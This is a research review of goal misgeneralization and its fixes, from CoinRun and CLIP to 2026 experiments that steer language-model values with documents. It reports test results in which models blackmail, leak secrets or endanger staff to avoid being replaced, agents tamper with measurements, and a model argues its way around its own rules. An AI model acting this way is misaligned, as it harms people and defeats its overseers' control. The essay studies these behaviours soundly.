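Across six datasets with perfect spurious correlations, this method worked better than DivDis and D-BAT when the guessed minimum was at or just below the real share of examples on which the rules conflicted. A minimum of 50% gave poor results when the rules conflicted less often than that. On the original Waterbirds data, a minimum of 50% gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 51.1% for ERM, while a minimum of 10% gave only 53.9%. Daniels and colleagues measured 67.7% for DivDis on the same data, whereas Lee and colleagues had reported at least 81.0%. The gap is another sign of how much these scores depend on the set-up.

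Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem closer to learned goals. A language model learns to predict measurements of whether an AI agent's actions had a good outcome, but in some cases the agent has tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. Measurements that look good are a proxy for a good outcome, and the task is to tell real successes from faked ones. ACE used no measurements from cases where tampering was possible. It was competitive with existing detectors, though the best of them scored higher on both datasets.

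The heads can still disagree about something irrelevant, so the intended rule may not be among the candidates. In CoinRun, one human choice was enough because the coin was among the goals ACE had found, and the person could not have chosen it otherwise.

### Asking an expert

An agent with the wrong goal might do less damage if it handed over control whenever it was unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The weak agent had trained with the coin always on the right. Another agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the expert and stood in for a human supervisor. The weak agent played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose its next action whenever its uncertainty crossed a threshold.

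All five measures of uncertainty tested, each based on the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible actions, led to better results than no help, even when the agent rarely asked for it. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, having already passed the coin. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

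Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw images, where the coin takes up few pixels. But an agent that asked for help just as often, at random moments, did about as well as the agents with anomaly detectors and significantly better than those that relied on action probabilities. As in DomainBed, the simplest baseline was hard to beat. Random requests probably help because they come throughout the level, so the expert can steer the agent before it passes the coin.

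Much better timing is possible. The researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. This is impractical because it requires training in the new conditions, but it indicates how much the timing could improve. Both controllers far outperformed every other strategy. The one that received the game image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The one that received only the weak agent's internal features called the expert less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

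Trinh and colleagues suggest that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, the problem is worse than in the Waterbirds networks, which had at least learned to recognize the birds. No rule for when to ask for help could then detect a misplaced coin from the agent's features alone. The evidence is indirect, though, because asking for help near ledges may have worked well enough even if the features do represent the coin. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

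### Objective or information?

None of these methods corrected a goal using only the data on which ordinary training had failed, when those data contained no conflict between the goals. Each relied on some further source, and performance fell when the researchers reduced or removed it:

| Method | Information that separates the goals | Result with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | A correct reward in distinguishing levels | Fails if sampling and editing produce no such levels |
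| ACE in CoinRun | Unlabelled new levels and one human choice | 65.42% instead of 71.70% without the choice |
| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled examples on which the rules conflict, and a way to choose a rule | Chance-level accuracy if the rules never conflict |
| Asking for help | An expert's actions | The agent runs past the coin without help |

Other proposals fit the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model, and a 2023 thesis that Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite gives the agent a description of its task in words. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't use a separate set of unlabelled examples, but models still cannot learn to give different answers without some examples on which two acceptable rules differ.

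A better objective can still help when the data contain a little evidence against the proxy, by giving that evidence much more weight. The replay adversary in the corner game is close to a loss-only fix, because it uses the same level generator and reward as ordinary training and changes only which levels the agent practises on. It prevented goal misgeneralization with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training needed about 10%. GroupDRO's success on Waterbirds likewise depended on a few training pictures that broke the spurious correlation.

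These results support the low forecast for fixing the problem in the original CoinRun levels by changing only the loss. They also suggest that a fix is considerably more likely to work if training includes even a few cases where the goals conflict, and the reward is correct in those cases. So far, the evidence for this comes from mazes and image datasets in which researchers knew the proxy and could create the conflicts themselves.

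## Does more varied training data secure the intended goal?

The algorithms that corrected a learned goal all relied on information that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. Designers can supply such information more directly by training on more varied data with the ordinary objective. This approach has a better record than new objectives in image classification, and it worked in CoinRun with very few extra levels. But it may fail when the right answer depends on something the learner cannot observe.

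### Why CLIP was robust

CLIP is an image–text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Before CLIP, years of work on new algorithms had not made ImageNet classifiers more robust on tests such as ImageNetV2, a newer test set meant to resemble the original. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6.

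CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls each image's vector towards that of its own caption. They needed a measure that does not reward a model just for being more accurate overall, so they used effective robustness:

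ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new test − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

Here β is the accuracy that an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score would have on the new test. If a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier both score 75% on ImageNet, the CLIP model should score about 69% on ImageNetV2 and the ordinary classifier about 63%. The 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

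Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation by finding that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test whether the captions mattered, Fang and colleagues retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

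They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained with all the captions. Changing the test prompts in more than a hundred ways improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses. Contrastive losses did little or nothing for networks trained on ImageNet. That left the kinds of images in the training set as the main cause of the robustness.

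This result could mean that varied images teach a network features that work anywhere, or only that the web contains many images like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) favoured the first explanation, because CLIP still did well when trained without images that closely resembled test images. But removing near-copies of particular sketches leaves millions of other sketches in the training data, so the second explanation may still be right.

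Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to build classifiers that separate natural photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. With these they assembled a training set of 57 million natural photographs and cleaned the usual test sets in the same way. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets with and without renditions:

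| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, and adding photographs did not make up the loss. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random web images, at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images. The photographs helped somewhat, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

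Partial coverage may not be enough either. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirms that training on more domains helps models generalize to new ones. But models that had seen only some object classes in the test domain often did slightly worse than models that had never seen that domain. Perhaps a model that has seen sketches of dogs but never of chairs learns that a sketch is unlikely to be a chair, which would be a new spurious correlation.

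CLIP's training data gave it robustness that new algorithms had not achieved, but largely because the data included the test conditions. This suggests that for learned goals, the volume of data matters less than whether it includes situations in which the goal and its proxy differ.

### A few misplaced coins

CoinRun's original levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents, with the same reward, on mixtures in which between 0 and 20% of the levels had the coin in a random place. With just 2% of such levels, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level far less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further.

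A rough calculation shows how little evidence this was. Armstrong and colleagues' rightward script picked up about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident. If an agent that ignores the coin does the same, its habit costs it a coin in 45% of the altered levels:

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

Going right therefore loses less than 1% of the available reward, yet even this loss changed what most agents learned to do. The share needed varies between games, and two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used required considerably more.

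The result has the same limitation as CLIP's, because the added levels were of the same kind as the test levels. Langosco and colleagues point out that this is their only experiment in which agents saw the test conditions during training. It shows that ordinary training can teach an agent the right goal when some levels separate that goal from the proxy, but not whether the agent would also resist a proxy that nobody had thought to separate from the goal.

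Counterexamples must also differ enough from the usual case. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. If the cheese is always near the corner, heading for the corner still brings the agent close to it.

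In some cases more data cannot help until someone decides what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not yellow things, and nothing in the training data indicates which they wanted. Adding levels with both objects would resolve the ambiguity, but only after the designers had chosen which one to reward.

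### Shorts and ice cream

In CoinRun the agent can see the coin, so the rule "go to the coin" is right in every level. One objection to relying on varied data is that some tasks have no such rule, because the right answer depends on a cause the agent does not observe.

Suppose that a model must predict whether someone wearing shorts will buy ice cream. When it is sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time, and when it is not, they do so 10% of the time. The model sees the shorts but not the weather. In one town, 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, and in another town only 20% are. The true rates are

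Sunny town: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Cloudy town: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the training data contain equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each town, ERM learns the average:

(0.74 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.50

This is 24 points too low in the sunny town and 24 points too high in the cloudy one. It is also the best single answer for the pooled data, so ERM has done its job, and a million more records from the same two towns would not change it. Nor is it enough for the training data to include the town where people will use the model. If a share w of the records comes from the sunny town, the learned rate is

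0.74w + 0.26(1 − w) = 0.26 + 0.48w

which equals 0.74 only when w = 1. Every record from the cloudy town makes the model worse in the sunny one. The technical name for this situation is concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the visible features.

Designers can solve this problem in three ways, each with a drawback. They can match the training mixture to the place where the model will be used, which requires knowing how sunny that place is. They can measure the weather and give it to the model. Or they can label each record with its town, so that the model learns 74% for one and 26% for the other. A label does not help in a town absent from the training data unless it also carries information about the weather there.

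The problem becomes more serious when a model acts on its predictions. Shorts predict ice cream sales because sunny weather leads to both. Handing out free shorts would therefore not raise sales, and might lower them, since people in shorts are already cooler. An agent that learned from sales records and now acts to raise sales might hand out shorts anyway. It would then be competently pursuing something that merely accompanied success in its training data, which is goal misgeneralization that comes from mistaking correlation for causation.

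This supports a broader argument against relying on scale alone. Developers pretrain large models by ERM on fixed datasets, and many of the causes behind the data are unobserved. Training therefore encourages reliance on correlations that hold only on average. People then use the models as agents, whose actions create situations in which those correlations no longer hold.

Experiments with simulated robots support part of this. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compares methods that learn by copying an expert's behaviour, each with and without an adjustment for unobserved causes and with all other settings equal. When the distribution of those causes shifted after training, the success rate of every unadjusted method fell to nearly zero. The adjusted versions kept significantly more of their performance, although one also failed completely on the hardest mazes. The change of algorithm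 made a large difference here, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about which variables influence which, and plain imitation lacks that information.

It is much less clear how often unobserved causes lead to wrong goals and not just to worse predictions. In language data, such causes might include the website a text came from or the memory limit of the computer a program was written for. A model that guesses these wrongly will write a worse sentence or a slower program, but it is hard to see why it would acquire a dangerous goal. Many small, unrelated causes are also less worrying than a single unobserved cause that affects the whole dataset.

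### Can a large model infer what it cannot see?

Critics of this argument reply that a neural network can infer unobserved causes. If people in shorts also buy sunscreen on some days, the model can infer that those days are sunny. Defenders answer that a model can generate many possible causes but needs labels or experiments to identify the real one. The critics are more persuasive about prediction, because a model that has enough other signs of sun does not need to observe the sun itself, and the gap between 50% and 74% shrinks. But the defenders' answer is stronger when the model is used to choose actions, since sunscreen and shorts might predict sales equally well without either of them raising sales.

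A bolder reply is that scale itself favours causal knowledge. A true account of how the world works explains a lot of data with few assumptions, while each spurious correlation has to be recorded separately. As a model compresses its data better, it should discard the spurious correlations, or at least learn which correlations are doubtful. Defenders of the causal objection find this possible but speculative. A model can also know the causal account and still use a spurious correlation when it reduces the loss.

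Models can read about causes in their training text, but the same gap remains between describing a cause and acting on it. *CausalGame* (2026) tested language models as agents in games where unobserved causes, biased samples and faulty measurements affect whether the agent survives. The best possible strategy survives about 82% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 survived 66.8% of the time, 67.8% with a larger reasoning budget and 65.4% with the largest. Agents that survived often did not identify the hidden mechanism, so they apparently relied on trial and error. These comparisons varied the reasoning budget and not the amount of training data, so they leave the argument from compression open. But the results do count against the idea that reading about causes is already enough.

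Other critics expect training data to become so broad that no input in deployment is truly new, or developers to keep retraining models on fresh data. Broad data is least likely to suffice for tasks that people cannot do themselves, since nobody can provide examples of them. Retraining by ERM on fresh data may replace old spurious correlations with new ones that fit the latest conditions. Retraining also comes too late if the model's own actions cause a sudden change and serious harm before the next update.

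The most important open question in this dispute is whether fine-tuning on a modest amount of well-chosen data can override spurious correlations from pretraining. If it can, the flaws of pooled data matter much less. The Waterbirds networks are an encouraging precedent, since they needed only a new last layer and a small balanced dataset.

*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) is also encouraging. It fine-tunes a language model on questions about simulated causal systems, such as what would happen if someone changed one variable, or what would have happened if a variable had been different. The model generates solutions, trains on the correct ones, and moves on to larger systems. With the total fixed at 64,800 questions, this progression worked better than the alternatives, and accuracy rose when more questions were added. But the simulator provides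 the right answer to every question, so this too is a case of adding correct labels.

### What a second stage of training does to a goal

In Brown and Young's maze experiments, early goals survived a second stage of training, which shows how hard it can be to replace a goal. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, each containing an object such as a red cross. Brown and Young first trained twelve agents, each with a different goal object, to cover every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each copy on a different second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. To measure an agent's preferences, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first over 100 attempts. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects, and so 276 pairs.

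An agent trained to seek a single object could have behaved erratically when faced with two unfamiliar ones. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, much like a chess rating:

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the favourite in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, leaving out near-ties.

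The preferences were coherent but often differed from those the latest stage of training rewarded. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned the new feature poorly. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone did. Some agents already liked a feature of the new goal, so they needed no adjustment when the goal changed and had little reason to learn anything else.

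Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Designers who used either result to predict which feature an agent would follow could easily be wrong in the other setting.

Varied mazes had made the agents better at moving around, but agents whose training goals included more different features went on to pursue more kinds of objects, which was an unwelcome effect.

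Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. They call the method latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by a list w of ten numbers, roughly one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ · S w

and the agent goes for it, when it is the only object, with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The matrix S, fitted to data, expresses how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it confuses. Training on a goal raises that goal's value until it reaches a ceiling 1/τ, where τ allows for imperfect agents. If training runs until that point, the new list is

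w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

An example with invented numbers shows why early goals persist. Let all features be equally noticeable and never confused, let the ceiling be 2, and start every value at zero:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1 and divides it between "red" and "cross". It doesn't lower the value of diamonds, because none appear in the second stage. At the end, a red cross is worth 2 and a red diamond is worth 2.5, so this simplified agent still prefers its first goal.

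Suppose the second stage also puts a red diamond in each maze, with no reward for reaching it. The same model predicts that the first adjustment will be in the proportions +0.76 for "cross", −0.67 for "diamond" and only +0.09 for "red". Training now mainly corrects shape, the feature that separates the two objects, because the unrewarded diamond makes every maze a distinguishing situation.

The full model has 57 fitted numbers and covers 298 agents, including 190 that saw such unrewarded objects at some point in training, with or without a second goal. Its average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. Giving every agent its own fitted scores would reduce this only to 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the model to single-stage agents alone, it still predicted two-stage agents much better than guessing, with an error of 0.185 compared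 with 0.378. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, but one that ignored all but the last stage did considerably worse.

The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two training stages, with a single run for each agent. Frontier models go through longer and more varied training, and nobody can list their possible goals as combinations of colour and shape. But the results make it risky to assume that the last stage of training determines a model's goal.

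### Finding the situations that matter

Varied training data helps secure the intended goal when it includes cases where the goal and the proxy require different behaviour, and when the reward is correct in those cases. Other kinds of variety are not a substitute for such cases.

Designers do not always have to guess the proxy in advance. A level generator that places every object independently at random breaks all the correlations between their positions. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels can also find useful cases, as long as the generator can produce them. But both approaches work only if someone has let the generator vary the relevant feature, and the features most likely to cause trouble are those that nobody thought to vary.

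Supplying the correct label can be the harder part. Suppose trainers reward a language model for honesty, and it learns to be honest only when someone can check. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the model believes that nobody can detect a lie. To reward the right behaviour in those cases, trainers must know the truth without the model realizing that they do.

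## Can pretraining and fine-tuning data steer what language models value?

Trainers cannot easily reward honesty when nobody can check it, but they can train a model on text about honesty. Several groups tried this in 2026, writing documents about how a good AI system behaves and often why. They hoped the model would then learn the intended goal when its later training data fit more than one goal. Such text need not contain situations in which the goal and its proxy conflict, because it can also work by changing which of the two the model is inclined to learn.

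### Stories about well-behaved AI

The web contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on these accounts makes a model behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. For two more, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems behave well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's.

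The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had generated thousands of matching training documents for each of 2,671 questions, but none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

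| Training text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Questions without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions without matching documents. But these questions had the same two-option format and covered similar dangers. A model that could not tell the options apart would also score 50%, so part of the improvement may come from models recognizing the "aligned" answer more reliably.

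Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same conversations, which included safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The good documents lowered average accuracy on seven ability tests by two to four points. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, and they did not use reinforcement learning.

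OpenAI used the same documents in its midtraining experiment, where their effect faded in tests further from the training material. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the good documents and another copy on as many tokens of the bad ones. A third copy got neither set, and all three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks.

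The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller. In chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones each scored higher on one evaluation and roughly tied on the rest. Both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents, perhaps because training on any documents about alignment makes the subject more salient. In agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

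The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues also added about 500 million tokens of good documents at the end of base training, and after fine-tuning this worked almost as well as adding ten times as much throughout (15.2% misaligned choices compared with 13.2%). The studies differed more in their tests and later training. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its result is good evidence that these documents do little by themselves for a reasoning model. But if documents mainly change what a model learns from later safety training, the experiment could not have detected that effect.

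Alternatively, midtraining may come too late. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each comment assessed the preceding text against a written constitution. For one model with 3 billion parameters, the comments appeared throughout its 500 billion tokens of training. For another, the same comments appeared only at the end. Both models were then fine-tuned identically.

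On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The model with late comments did no better than one without any. The gap between early and late comments was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, so starting early may matter more for larger models. Late comments were, however, enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests.

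This fits Tice and colleagues' success with late documents if late training is enough for tests that resemble the documents and early training matters for tests that resemble them less. But the early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations used the same voice as the comments. Nobody has yet tested whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning.

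### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether documents change what a model learns from later examples. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no further reason. The conversations fit all three explanations, just as CoinRun's training levels fit two goals.

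Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Neither subject had come up in the cheese conversations.

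The documents might have had this effect without the cheese, simply by making the models favour affordability or America. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects in an approximate replication with six models. Let T(m, f) be the strength of a value, where m is 1 if the model trained on the documents and f is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. The quantity of interest is

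[T(1, 1) − T(0, 1)] − [T(1, 0) − T(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the documents' effect on a model also trained on the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect on a model that isn't. If the documents only teach the model their own message, the brackets are equal and the result is zero.

Testing six models on two values gave twelve results. Seven were positive with a confidence interval that excluded zero, though one only barely did. The other five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values (+0.16) and none for affordability (−0.04). Documents can therefore steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but at this scale the effect is small and unreliable.

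Li and colleagues had stronger results in a test closer to real safety concerns. They used a honeypot evaluation, a scenario that gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it, which it could prevent by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents, 41 million tokens in all, discussed why fear of being shut down distorts judgment and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations without tools.

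| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions (%) | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The middle row is a fair and reasonably strong baseline, modelled on an existing method called deliberative alignment. Documents also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given score by a factor of 10 to 60. But when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to 80,000 examples, the baseline caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods scored close to zero. For that model, documents were a substitute for more demonstrations, and the test was too easy to show whether they offered anything else.

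### Two percent of contrary examples

Baines and colleagues also built a task that resembles CoinRun more closely. In an invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that allocates work by qualifications and fairness, regardless of cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of the two rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules select the same crew.

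When the rules conflicted in testing, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning data was consistent with either rule, so the documents determined which one each model usually followed.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In the first model's data, always following the charter gets those 164 assignments wrong, while always minimizing cost gets every assignment right. Fine-tuning therefore penalizes always following the charter, and the documents no longer provide a training signal to counter this.

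So a modest amount of fine-tuning data can override an inclination from earlier training, at least in a simple task. This helps if the contrary examples are correct, as they were when 2% of CoinRun's levels had a misplaced coin. But if the examples come from a faulty reward, a few mistakes could undo the effect of training on many documents.

Baines and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in the email-agent test. With the documents and good fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 6% of the time, close to Li and colleagues' figure. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples taught the opposite lesson, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for the model trained without the documents. When 20% did, the model trained with the documents took harmful actions as often as one with no alignment training. Qwen3-32B's behavior worsened more slowly as the share of reversed examples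 grew.

Li and colleagues published a flatter curve for the same experiment, but it started at about 50% harmful actions, whereas their main result for the same training was 5%. A model that already misbehaves half the time has less room to get worse, so the replication is more informative.

Another experiment is relevant to rules that trainers cannot demonstrate. The documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the fine-tuning examples did not involve two of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses in 53% of test cases with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, followed them in 37% of cases with the documents and 26% without. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without giving worked examples.

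In another setting, the documents described a fictional version of Python. Before the final fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the language's unusual rules in 75% of the problems that called for them. The final fine-tuning, on examples that demonstrated four other rules, lowered this to 50%.

These experiments mostly used one random seed per condition, and AI companies may have better training methods. But the experiments are the closest test so far of whether documents can prevent goal misgeneralization in a language model. They indicate that documents can settle which goal a model learns when the other evidence is evenly balanced, but that even slight evidence for a different goal outweighs them.

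### Near copies and reasons

Anthropic has reported more success with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three honeypot evaluations, in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They began with the obvious method, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the evaluations, using only responses that avoided such misbehavior.

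| Fine-tuning data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Near copies of the test, with good actions | 30 | 15 |
| Near copies, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3 |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The second row is surprising given the earlier results. The near copies were distinguishing situations with the right answer attached, the kind of data that fixed the agent in CoinRun, yet they removed only a third of the misbehaviour. In many of the training responses, the model had ignored the chance to misbehave. To get better responses, the researchers instructed the model to think about its values, then deleted the instruction before training on the results. The actions were as good as before, but the responses now included reasons for them.

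The advice data was less like the test. In these conversations the user faces a dilemma, and the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Three million tokens of advice data were as effective as 85 million tokens of near copies. The model trained on advice data also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas the near copies barely improved behaviour outside the scenarios they imitated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

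The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. As the last step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the conversations were still advice about dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice itself or both.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. Together, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that Claude treated the test as the opening of a drama and behaved as AI characters usually do in fiction. In line with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

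### What later training does to a value

In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Three versions of a smaller model prepared with constitutional documents kept their lead over a fourth without them after all four were trained in environments that reward harmless behaviour. This was a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks rewarded neither good nor bad values, and the effect mostly disappeared. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 with supervised fine-tuning.

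Even harmless training data can weaken a model's values. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, and all of them became less aligned, though the model with early comments kept its advantage. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely reversed the damage. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly reports that general data preserved a trained behaviour when the researchers mixed it in from the start, but eroded the behaviour when they added the data afterwards.

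Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the hardest case, in which later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a constitution of five rules, using documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. By 120 steps the two were about level. Rewarding the model for following the constitution on other prompts at the same time slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%.

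The trained model retained its rules. In 92% of the cases where it gave a harmful answer, its written reasoning first included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a prison knife is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of such cases.

Explaining the rules made little difference here. Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions: one gave no reasons for its rules, one said the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one derived the rules from American interests. None held up consistently better than the others. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found that explaining the values behind rules reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted the rules to excuse harm, from 20% to 2%.

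The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues did not reward the model for breaking its rules. The reasons also differed in quality. One reason for not helping someone make a weapon was that America's lead in AI depends on public trust. That is a weak reason, and a better one might hold up longer. Each constitution also had only one training run.

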